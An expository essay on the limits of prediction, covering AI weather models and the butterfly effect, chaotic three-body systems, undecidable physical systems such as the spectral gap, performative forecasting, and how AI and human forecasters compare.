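AI weather models have improved forecasting considerably. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Leading forecasting centres have begun to use them operationally. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) says they excel at forecasts of up to 15 days.

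AI weather models do worse on events unlike anything in their training data. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* covers a study in which physics-based models still forecast extremes better. One of the researchers called the result a "warning shot" against replacing those models too quickly.

Good forecasts within two weeks don't show whether the two-week limit is real. The errors in today's estimates of the atmosphere's starting state are large enough that they mostly grow directly in the large weather patterns. Atmospheric scientists Tobias Selz and George Craig estimate that forecasters would have to cut these starting errors to about a tenth of their present size before the butterfly effect became the main source of forecast error. Until then, better observations and models, including AI models, can keep extending the range of useful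 forecasts.

### Whether AI models reproduce the butterfly effect

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models against ICON, a physics-based model. They ran each model five times from starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and measured how quickly the winds in the five runs diverged.

In the most detailed version of ICON, the variance between the runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly around rain and storms. Two of the AI models, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, showed no fast growth. The other four showed some, but it came from numerical noise and was unrelated to rain. In two of these, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip, which rounds numbers more coarsely.

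They then varied the size of the initial differences and let the runs continue for 45 days. ICON's forecast range levelled off at 12 to 13 days, as Lorenz's theory predicts. In the AI models without noise, each further reduction in the initial error added the same amount of time, as in the simple horizon formula. If those models were right, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examined four newer probabilistic AI models and concluded that future models need better physical constraints.

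Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small, fast features. They tested this on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, using 12 networks of identical design. Networks trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data showed rapid error growth much like the real system's, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

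The same trade-off appears in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gives skilful forecasts for 9.3 days and has no butterfly effect. The one-hour version shows something resembling a butterfly effect, but its forecasts stay skilful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that AI models do well partly because they learn the average effect of small features on large ones without reproducing the rapid growth of small errors.

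They also trained networks to run the weather backwards, which should be nearly impossible because friction and mixing erase information about the past. One network still reconstructed the weather skilfully up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead when forecasting. Such AI models therefore seem to learn a smoother system than the real atmosphere, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how predictable the atmosphere is.

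Selz and Craig find no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms the models' everyday forecasts, which start with errors far larger than a butterfly's influence. They suggest that its absence could matter in some rare weather patterns.

### The 30-day experiment

Vonich and Hakim studied the limit by asking whether a slightly different starting state could have produced a much better forecast. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and 732 starting times in 2020, two for each day.

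For each starting time, the researchers ran GraphCast, compared its forecast with the actual weather, and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. They then adjusted the numbers slightly and repeated the process many times. Ten days into the forecast, the average squared error was 86% lower than in the original forecasts, and every case improved by at least 77%. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in weather analyses.

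In a subset of 61 cases, Vonich and Hakim optimised the starting state against 32 days of weather. The correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal conditions stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant for 33 days. Forecasters usually treat 0.6 as the minimum for a useful forecast.

The longer runs needed more digits, as expected from the horizon formula. With 32-bit numbers, optimising over more than 14 days was not worthwhile because of rounding, so Vonich and Hakim switched to 64-bit numbers for the 32-day runs.

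These were hindcasts, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather that followed. Voosen (2025), in *30-day forecast?*, also points out that the tests used historical data, not real-time conditions. Lorenz said in 1972 that the conclusive proof that good forecasts are possible beyond two weeks would be a method that generally produced them. The hindcasting method does not meet that standard, because nobody could have used it to forecast in advance.

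Vonich and Hakim nevertheless argued that the existence of such starting states matters. Their runs matched the real atmosphere for a month, which should have been impossible from any starting state if small errors always ruined large patterns within two weeks. They thought the simplest explanation was that small-scale errors affect large patterns only weakly. If so, the missing butterfly effect in AI models might not be a serious defect.

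The adjustments may instead have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the difference could come from converting the data for Pangu-Weather, which also accepts fewer inputs. But Pangu-Weather would probably have improved more if the adjusted states had simply been closer to the truth. Selz and Craig think conventional models are more reliable on this question because they found physical inconsistencies in the AI models.

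In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim reported results that weaken their original interpretation. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day stretch of weather. The table gives the average results for 36 starting times in 2017.

| What they adjusted | Reduction in GraphCast's error over ten days |
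|---|---|
| The starting state (10.8 million numbers) | 79% |
| The model (about 180,000 numbers) | 76% |
| Both together | 80% |
| The model, with a separate correction for each day | 87% |

Changing the model worked almost as well as changing the starting state, so we can't tell from a better fit which of the two was wrong. The last method had the most freedom to adapt to one run of weather, so its correction is more likely to have fitted chance features of that run.

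They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast too. Pangu-Weather's benefit rose from 14% to 21%, but GraphCast's benefit from the new starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%. Much of the original gain therefore seems to have been specific to GraphCast. Even agreement between the two models is imperfect evidence, because *The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that different AI models represent the atmosphere in similar ways and so might share mistakes.

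Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result shows a longer natural limit. That seems right. Their experiment doesn't refute the two-week limit, though that limit still rests on simulations and an incomplete theory. An AI system might use existing observations better and push useful forecasts closer to the limit, or show that the limit is longer than most meteorologists think. But if Lorenz's picture is roughly right, even a much more intelligent system can't predict the details of the weather a month ahead from the data anyone could collect.

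### Three bodies and the Planck length

Weather models are always approximate, so some forecast error comes from the model. Three stars or black holes moving under Newton's law of gravity are a simpler case, because the equations are exact and short. Their motion is often chaotic, and in some cases even the best conceivable measurement would not be good enough to predict it.

*On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) studies one example with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1681 per unit of the model's time. It takes the smallest meaningful error in position to be the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, below which many physicists doubt that distance means anything. Measured against the diameter of the Milky Way, this is an error of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵⁶. By the horizon formula, the error becomes as large as the galaxy after

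ln(1 / (1.8 × 10⁻⁵⁶)) / 0.1681 ≈ 764 units of time.

That is about 185 doublings. If the system lasts longer than this, a difference too small to have any physical meaning can determine where the bodies end up.

Other three-body systems magnify errors much faster. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (2020), Boekholt and colleagues simulated three bodies that start at rest and fall towards one another. They ran each simulation forwards and then backwards. If the bodies didn't return to their starting positions, rounding errors had grown too large and the calculation needed more digits. Extending the results to massive black holes, they concluded that up to 5% of such triples would need starting positions specified more finely than the Planck length to pass this test. A follow-up, *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body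 systems II* (2023), describes these systems as fundamentally unpredictable.

Chaotic three-body systems are still computable in the mathematical sense. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) used a program that can carry as many digits as it needs to simulate bodies whose starting positions differed by only 1/320 of a Planck length. Even at that scale, it found regions of regular motion among the chaotic ones. A tiny disturbance has little effect on a system that starts in a regular region, so some three-body systems remain predictable even though others with similar starting conditions are not.

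### Why averages and probabilities last longer

A forecaster who can no longer predict the exact path of a chaotic system may still predict how often different things happen. In the doubling example, somebody who knows only the first 30 binary digits can't predict the number after 30 steps. But the unknown digits could be anything, so the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that it is below 0.3 is 30%, whatever the first 30 digits were. The same growth of errors that ruins the detailed forecast spreads the possible outcomes into a regular pattern that doesn't depend on the starting state.

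Lorenz proposed that over the years butterflies neither increase nor decrease the number of tornadoes, and at most change the order in which tornadoes and other weather events occur. The long-run frequency of these events depends on more stable conditions, such as the strength of sunlight and the temperature of the oceans. This is why anyone can predict that next July in London will be warmer than next January, although nobody can predict the temperature on a particular afternoon in either month.

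Forecasts of weekly or monthly averages can also stay accurate for longer than daily forecasts, because some errors cancel out. If a storm arrives on Thursday instead of Tuesday, the forecasts for both days are wrong, but the forecast of the week's total rainfall may still be right. Lorenz suggested that weekly rainfall and average temperatures might be predictable further ahead than whole weather patterns.

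For shorter ranges, forecasters estimate probabilities by running a model many times, typically about 50, from slightly different starting states. If it rains in 15 of 50 runs, they can put the chance of rain at about 30%. The spread of the runs also indicates how predictable the weather is that day, since errors grow faster from some starting states than from others. Palmer reports that relief agencies now use such forecasts to send food, medicine and shelter before a disaster, once the probability of extreme weather passes a preset threshold.

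## Physical systems whose long-run behaviour is undecidable

Some physical models are unpredictable even when the starting state is known exactly, whereas weather forecasts fail because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly. A program can calculate what such a model does after any given number of steps, but no program can determine, for every starting state, whether the model will ever do a particular thing. This is because the model can act as a computer, so questions about its long-run behaviour include the halting problem.

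In an ordinary chaotic system, forecasters can often still calculate long-run averages. In a system with "Turing chaos", a term used in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012), even these averages can be uncomputable.

### A Turing machine inside a square

Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that a single particle moving under suitable forces in three dimensions can act as a Turing machine. His construction stores the machine's tape in the digits of two numbers. Suppose the symbol under the head and those to its right are 1, 0, 1 and then all 0s, while the symbols to its left, reading outwards, are 1, 1 and then all 0s. These lists give the binary numbers x = 0.101 and y = 0.11, which are 0.625 and 0.75 in decimal. The point (0.625, 0.75) in a square then represents the whole tape.

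The symbol under the head is the first digit of x, so it is 1 if the point is in the right half of the square and 0 if in the left. To move the head one cell to the right, we take the first digit off x and put it at the front of y, which gives x = 0.01 and y = 0.111. This stretches the square horizontally and squeezes it vertically. If we use a separate square for each state, the machine's rule table becomes a finite list of instructions for cutting, stretching and moving pieces of squares.

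The machine halts if and only if the point eventually reaches the square for the halting state. No program can determine, for every starting point, whether this happens, even though each starting point has finitely many digits and anyone can compute its path step by step.

### Fluids and billiard balls

Mathematicians have since shown that more familiar physical systems can simulate Turing machines. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2020), Cardona, Miranda and colleagues designed a steady flow of a fluid without viscosity whose particle paths simulate a universal Turing machine. Some questions about these paths are therefore undecidable, as Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas explained in *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021).

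That flow fills a three-dimensional sphere with a specially adapted geometry. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024), by the same three mathematicians, describes another flow that is in ordinary three-dimensional space but extends to infinity. They built it from a planar flow, which still computes correctly after small errors only if the errors shrink quickly with distance.

Viscosity doesn't necessarily prevent computation either. In 2026 Dyhr, González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas published a construction in which viscous fluids on certain curved spaces perform computation. They chose flows for which the viscous term in the Navier–Stokes equations is zero, so viscosity doesn't slow the fluid.

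Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, proved that one billiard ball on a flat table with fixed walls can act as a universal computer. Moore had suspected that such a system was too simple. The ball is a point that moves without friction, and its sideways position in a corridor encodes the tape and the position of the head. Parabolic walls shift this position when the head moves. Another wall has many small flat pieces, which send the ball left if the symbol under the head is 0 and right if it is 1.

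If the machine halts, the ball hits a wall head-on and retraces its path forever. Otherwise, the path never repeats. Therefore, no program can determine, for every starting position, whether the ball's path is periodic.

The table is finite, but its walls need infinitely fine detail. When the head is ten cells from the start, the wall needs about a million flat pieces for each symbol. In a corridor one metre wide, each piece would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres across, narrower than a proton. Miranda and Ramos suggest, only by analogy with billiards, that near-collisions between planets or stars might also be undecidable.

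### The spectral gap

The best-known undecidable problem in physics is whether a material is gapped or gapless. The spectral gap is the energy a quantum system needs to move from its lowest possible energy to the next level. In a gapped material, this amount stays above some fixed positive value however large the sample is. In a gapless material, the levels above the lowest one merge into a continuous range as the sample grows. The difference affects how a material behaves at low temperatures, and a gap closes when the material goes through a quantum phase transition.

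In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved that no program can always determine from a material's description whether it is gapped or gapless. Their materials are square grids of identical atoms that interact only with their neighbours, by the same rules everywhere. For each whole number n, they describe a material that has a gap of at least 1 (in suitable units) if a universal Turing machine halts on input n, and is gapless if the machine runs forever.

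1. An angle in the interaction rules contains the binary digits of n, and a quantum computation reads them and passes them to the Turing machine.
2. The interactions add energy to any state in which one step of the computation doesn't follow correctly from the last. The state with the lowest energy is therefore a superposition of all the steps in a correct run. Nothing has to move, because this one state contains the whole history.
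3. A further interaction adds energy if the history includes the halting state. In a long history this single step has little weight, so the added energy would vanish as the grid grew. To prevent this, Cubitt and colleagues use a set of tiles that fit together only in a pattern of squares of many sizes, and run a copy of the machine along one edge of every square. If the machine halts, every large enough square adds a little energy, and the total grows without limit.
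4. They combine all this with a gapless material and add one state with zero energy. If the machine halts, the added energy pushes the continuous range of levels far above zero, which leaves a gap above the zero-energy state. If the machine never halts, the continuous range extends all the way down to the lowest level.

The theorem applies only to grids of unlimited size. For any finite grid, a computer can in principle calculate the energy levels to any accuracy. But a material whose machine halts can look gapless until its squares are large enough for the machine to finish, and then a gap suddenly appears. No program can calculate, for every such material, the size at which this happens. If the machine were the record-holding six-state Busy Beaver, a sample as large as the observable universe would still look gapless.

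Physicists often simulate small samples and extrapolate to large ones, but the theorem shows that no such method can work for every material. Proofs can't settle every case either. If ZF is consistent, a material that encodes the 215-state machine searching for a contradiction in ZF is gapless, but ZF cannot prove that it is.

Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial". Each atom needs an enormous number of internal states, and the interactions must take a very specific form. The theorem doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable for any natural material physicists are studying. People have proved that some materials are gapped and others gapless, and AI systems might settle more cases, as they have with Busy Beaver machines.

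Copeland and Shagrir regard the theorem as a counterexample to the total physical version of the Church–Turing thesis, if idealised systems count as physical. They know of no evidence that the total version is false in the actual universe. The theorem does not contradict the bold version, because a program can simulate any finite grid.

### A tiny change that restores decidability

In 2020 Cubitt, Perez-Garcia, Angelo Lucia and a fourth researcher extended the result to a single chain of atoms. But in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) prove that an arbitrarily small change to the interactions makes the problem decidable for this family of chains.

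Special marker atoms divide the chain into segments, and each segment runs a copy of the Turing machine. Each marker raises the energy by almost exactly as much as its segment lowers it. The net reduction is at most 1/2^(2^w) for a segment of w atoms, so it shrinks extremely quickly as segments get longer. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia add a small extra energy ε to each marker. Beyond some length, ε exceeds the net reduction, so a computer only has to check chains up to that length. For ε = 10⁻³⁰, seven atoms are enough, because the reduction is then at most 1/2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

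They chose this change specifically to disrupt the cancellation, so other small changes may not have the same effect. It is also unclear whether anything similar works in two dimensions, where the tiles form a much more rigid pattern.

### What noise does to a hidden computer

Moore's square has a similar weakness. Any error in x doubles each time the head moves right, so even slight noise soon destroys the tape's contents. Errors double in the same way in a neural network that reads an infinitely precise weight.

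Braverman, Grigo and Rojas studied whether a program can calculate the share of time a noisy system spends in each region in the long run. In their model, the state follows a fixed rule at each step and then moves a small random distance. Without noise, no program can calculate these shares for some computable systems on a line segment. With noise of size ε, a program can calculate them for almost every value of ε if the system is confined to a bounded region.

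This is plausible because noise blurs any detail much finer than ε, so we can divide the region into finitely many small cells and tabulate the chance of moving from each cell to any other. Ordinary algebra then gives the approximate share of time the system spends in each cell in the long run. If the noise follows a bell curve and the rule is simple enough, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits required.

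Noise therefore makes the next few steps harder to predict but the long-run statistics easier. However, bell-curve noise can move the state anywhere in the region, so the state will eventually enter the halting zone by chance, whatever the original machine would have done. Whether the noisy system halts therefore provides no information about that machine. The results also concern systems that change over time, so they don't directly apply to the spectral gap, which is a property of a material's energy levels.

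### The space-bounded thesis

Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2015) turned this idea into a new version of the Church–Turing thesis in *Space-Bounded Church-Turing Thesis and Computational Tractability of Closed Systems*. They define a system's memory as the most information it can carry from one moment to the next. Their thesis is that a closed system with s bits of memory, even if it runs forever, can compute only what a Turing machine can compute using memory polynomial in s.

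If a system's state is a point on a line segment of length 1, noise of size ε limits its usable memory to roughly log₂(1/ε) bits. Noise of one part in a million leaves about 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million states, even though the point may have infinitely many possible positions.

The thesis is a postulate, though theorems about particular kinds of noise support it. In *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure*, Braverman, Rojas and Schneider (2015) prove that a program with very little memory can calculate the long-run statistics of certain systems with bell-curve noise, and that no program can do so with much less.

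Quantum computers appear to violate the feasibility version of the thesis, which is about time, but they may be compatible with the space-bounded version. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one with only a quadratic increase in memory, if given far more time.

Noisy systems can still be undecidable under the thesis. Ordinary computers work reliably despite noise, and if their storage could grow without limit, general questions about their programs would be undecidable. Braverman, Schneider and Rojas also mention a system with a fixed number of dimensions that computes reliably under noise, but it needs an unbounded region to move in. For a closed system of limited size, the practical problem is how much computation a forecast takes.

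### Computational irreducibility and its shortcuts

Even predicting a system's state at a fixed time can require a lot of computation. Stephen Wolfram proposed in the 1980s that many physical processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting their behaviour takes almost as much work as simulating every step. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that update their colours simultaneously. In the simplest kind, a cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules.

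Some of these rules have shortcuts. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black, and white otherwise. To predict a cell after 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, we only need to look at the two starting cells that many places to its left and right. The cell will be black if exactly one of them is black.

No comparable shortcut is known for rule 110, which can simulate any Turing machine. Predicting it is provably as hard as any problem in P. If many processors working in parallel could skip most of the steps, they could do the same for every other problem in P, which most complexity theorists think is impossible. This is good evidence, but not proof, that rule 110 is irreducible. A computer can still forecast an irreducible process if it runs through the steps faster than the real process does.

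Forecasters often don't need every detail. In papers from 2004 and 2006, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld used coarse-graining to describe cellular automata on a larger scale. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour, and looked for a simpler rule that correctly predicted the blocks' colours without using the cells inside them. They found one for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata, including rule 110.

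Rule 146 is an example we can check by hand. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. We can group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all its cells are black. Three cells in a row can all be black only if the five cells centred on them were all black one step earlier, so after three steps a block is black exactly when it and the blocks on either side were black at the start. Areas of black blocks shrink steadily from their edges, so anyone can predict the blocks far ahead without simulating the cells.

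But this forecast leaves out nearly all the detail. If the cells start with random colours, only about one block in eight is black, and after three steps only about one in 512 is. Soon all the blocks are white, while the cells inside them keep changing in a complicated way. A coarse description is useful only if it keeps the features that people care about, as temperature and pressure do for a gas. Israeli and Goldenfeld's results show that such descriptions can exist even for an irreducible process, but they don't show that one exists for every question. AI may be good at finding such descriptions, as AI weather models suggest.

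### Does undecidability show that the universe is not a simulation?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue from these results that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. They assume that a complete computational theory of physics would be a consistent formal system with finitely many axioms and enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply. The theory would then be unable to prove some truths, which they identify with physical facts such as the detailed states of black holes. They also cite the spectral gap as one of several examples of undecidability in physics. They conclude that a simulation would leave out these unprovable facts because it can only follow an algorithm.

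Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that a program can follow rules without being able to prove everything about their consequences. Redden's example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid that can simulate any Turing machine. No program can determine for every starting pattern whether the pattern will eventually settle down, but an ordinary computer can easily calculate each new generation.

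This objection seems decisive, because a simulation of the universe would need to calculate what happens next, not answer every question about what will ever happen. The same distinction separates the total version of the thesis from the bold one.

Faizal and colleagues also rely on the Lucas–Penrose argument to claim that people can understand truths beyond any algorithm. They don't derive any fact about black holes that a simulation would get wrong. The undecidable materials they cite are mathematical models, and nobody has observed such a material giving an uncomputable result.

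Redden replies that nobody has shown hypercomputers to be physically possible "due to the Church-Turing thesis", but the mathematical version of the thesis doesn't rule them out, and the physical versions are part of what is in dispute. The better reason for doubt is that no experiment has found a process that computes an uncomputable function. Such a discovery would show that no ordinary computer could fully simulate our universe. It wouldn't rule out a simulation, because the simulators might have a hypercomputer too.

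## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about people can change the outcome because people read it and act on it, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure, and a forecast of a traffic jam can prevent the jam. Sometimes no published forecast can come true, even if the forecaster has perfect data and unlimited computing power. But most failed predictions about people have more ordinary causes, such as missing facts and chance.

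### Sequences that defeat their own predictor

Suppose a machine has to display which of two buttons a person will press next, and the person always looks at the display and presses the other one. The machine is always wrong, however sophisticated it is.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that a predictor can fail just as badly when nobody sees its predictions. In the paper, a predictor is a program that takes the first n bits of a sequence and always outputs a guess at the next one. For every such program, there is a computable sequence on which all its guesses are wrong.

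The proof is a diagonal argument. We run the predictor before the sequence has begun and take the opposite of its guess as the first bit. We then give it that bit, take the opposite of its next guess as the second bit, and so on. For example, suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the first bit is 1. Its next guess is 1, so the second bit is 0. That makes a tie, so the pattern repeats and the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The predictor gets every bit of this simple sequence wrong.

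The program that generates the sequence is the predictor plus a few instructions that reverse its guesses, so every short predictor fails on some sequence that has a short program. Legg concludes that a predictor must be at least about n bits long to learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate, where "learn" means that it eventually stops making mistakes. Predictors of roughly that length exist, but building one by Legg's method requires knowing how many programs of up to n bits keep producing output forever. No program can calculate this number for every n.

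Random guessing doesn't avoid the problem. The next bit in the sequence can be whichever one the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

Like the halting theorem, this result rules out any single program that handles every case. A different predictor could get the whole sequence right by running the program that generates it. A sequence that defeats a predictor this thoroughly is also unlikely to arise by accident, because its program in effect contains a copy of the predictor. But a rival with a copy of an AI model could produce one deliberately, by running the model to see which move it predicts and then making a different one.

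### A universal predictor that no computer can run

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that learns every computable sequence. It starts with every program that might be generating the data and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more. As each bit arrives, it discards the programs whose output doesn't match. It then predicts whichever next bit has the larger total weight among the remaining programs.

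If the shortest program for the sequence has K bits, the predictor makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence continues. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−K) and always matches the data, so the predictor never discards it. After each wrong prediction, the predictor discards at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−K), so it can halve at most K times. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the limit is 100 mistakes. If the source is random but has computable probabilities, a similar limit applies to the total error in the predictor's probabilities.

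The predictor is uncomputable because calculating its weights requires knowing which programs will ever output another bit, a form of the halting problem. Legg's theorem shows that no computable version exists, since for any computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which it gets every bit wrong. Practical methods such as Lempel–Ziv compression learn some complex sequences but not others.

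Even Solomonoff's predictor would fail with the two buttons. The person always presses the button it doesn't predict, and because the predictor is uncomputable, the sequence of presses is uncomputable too. The limit on the predictor's mistakes doesn't apply to such a sequence. A hypercomputer could run the predictor, but the predictions would still be wrong.

### When a published forecast can come true

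People rarely do the exact opposite of what a forecaster expects. Still, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing them could make them false. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* showed that a correct public forecast can exist even if people react to it. Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts that year.

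Suppose a navigation app publishes a probability p of a traffic jam on a bridge, and more drivers take another route when p is higher. Let f(p) be the actual probability of a jam after drivers react. The forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p.

If f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump, at least one self-consistent forecast exists. Because f(p) is always between 0 and 1, it can't be below p when p is 0 or above p when p is 1. So f(p) must equal p for some p from 0 to 1.

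For example, let

f(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p.

Without a warning, the chance of a jam is 70%. If the app publishes 70%, enough drivers stay away to reduce the chance to 42%, so the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 50%, the chance falls by 20 percentage points to 50%, so the forecast is right.

The app's developers could find this number without knowing the formula, by repeatedly publishing the latest observed frequency. Starting from 70%, they would publish 42%, then 53.2%, then 48.7%, getting closer to 50% each time. This method can fail if drivers react more sharply. Suppose the chance of a jam falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the forecast rises from 40% to 60%. A forecast of 50% is still self-consistent, but an app that started at 51% would publish 45%, then 75%, and then alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

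Now suppose drivers avoid the bridge only if the forecast is at least 50%. The chance of a jam is then 80% if p is below 50% and 20% otherwise. Every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high, so no published number can be right. Each value of f is easy to calculate, so the difficulty has nothing to do with computability.

Economists have disagreed about how often a correct forecast exists. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) argues that there is at least one in most cases where predictions seem to defeat themselves. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) had found that there may be none, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. The bridge example has only one number to get right, so it is much simpler than a forecast that must be correct for every combination of economic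 data.

### Models that change their own training data

Machine-learning researchers call this problem performative prediction, after a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its central idea is a distribution map, which gives the data that will result from using each possible model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a model's predictions change people's behaviour and developers then retrain the model on the changed data. For example, if doctors successfully treat the patients a model identifies as high-risk, such patients may appear low-risk in the new data.

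A model is performatively stable if no alternative would do better on the data that the model itself brings about, so retraining on that data gives no reason to change it. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when we judge each model on the data that it would bring about.

Stable and optimal models can be very different. Suppose depositors believe whatever forecast they see, and their reaction makes a bank's actual chance of failure equal to the forecast. Every forecast is then self-consistent. A forecaster who publishes 50% for every bank is perfectly calibrated, because half of the banks fail, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which ones will. This model is stable but far from optimal, because publishing 0% for every bank would also be correct, and no bank would fail.

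*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) extends the 1954 results to reactions that jump. It does this by choosing the forecast partly at random. On the bridge with the sudden jump, the app could publish 49% on a randomly chosen half of the days and 51% on the rest. Jams would occur on 80% of the 49% days and 20% of the 51% days, which averages 50%. The forecasts would seem accurate to anyone who rounded both to 50%, but not to anyone who checked the 49% and 51% days separately, so this is a weaker kind of success than a single forecast that comes true.

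Perdomo proves that an algorithm can efficiently find such forecasts for many sets of accuracy tests. The algorithm uses only the outcomes that follow each forecast, so it doesn't require a model of how people react. Quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves the remaining error. But Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass every test in a very broad set and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, like the 50% forecasts for banks.

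Other researchers have tried to learn how people react to a forecast. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a published prediction as one of the causes of the outcome, and cites Zillow's house-price estimates, which affect sale prices. To isolate the estimate's effect, researchers need cases where similar houses received different estimates.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that a company with enough influence can also make its predictions more accurate by changing people's behaviour. A video site that predicts what people will watch can make its predictions come true by putting those videos first. High accuracy is therefore not always evidence that a system understands people well.

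### How well AI forecasts events

In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in forecasting many kinds of events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that no AI had won it before.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The table shows the results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

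| Season | Professionals' average lead, in points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as this summer's about 94% of the time. The best professionals still seem to have an advantage, since four of the ten finished ahead of every bot.

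Results on ForecastBench, a separate test, are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) reports scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI system. The comparison relies on a statistical adjustment because the superforecasters answered different questions, in 2024.

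Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up. The company, which sells forecasts made by people, reports that language models haven't matched its superforecasters in work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also points out that the Metaculus questions are all short-term.

An AI system can match the best human forecasters without predicting events well. A perfect forecaster would score 100 on ForecastBench, and one who always answered 50% would score 50. A forecaster who gave the correct answer a probability of 68.9% every time would score 68.9. The superforecasters and the best AI systems therefore score closer to 50 than to 100, although nobody knows how high a score is achievable.

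### Why life outcomes are hard to predict

People's lives have proved even harder to forecast. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families, including school grades and household financial hardship. They had survey data on more than 4,200 families, from each child's birth to age nine. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all 160 submitted models did poorly. The best only modestly outperformed a simple formula with four variables chosen by an expert.

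The six outcomes might have been unusually difficult, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tested 484 outcomes from the same survey in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026). They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average.

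The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average for everybody. A formula with a single variable was usually almost as good as the selected model, with a median difference of 0.01.

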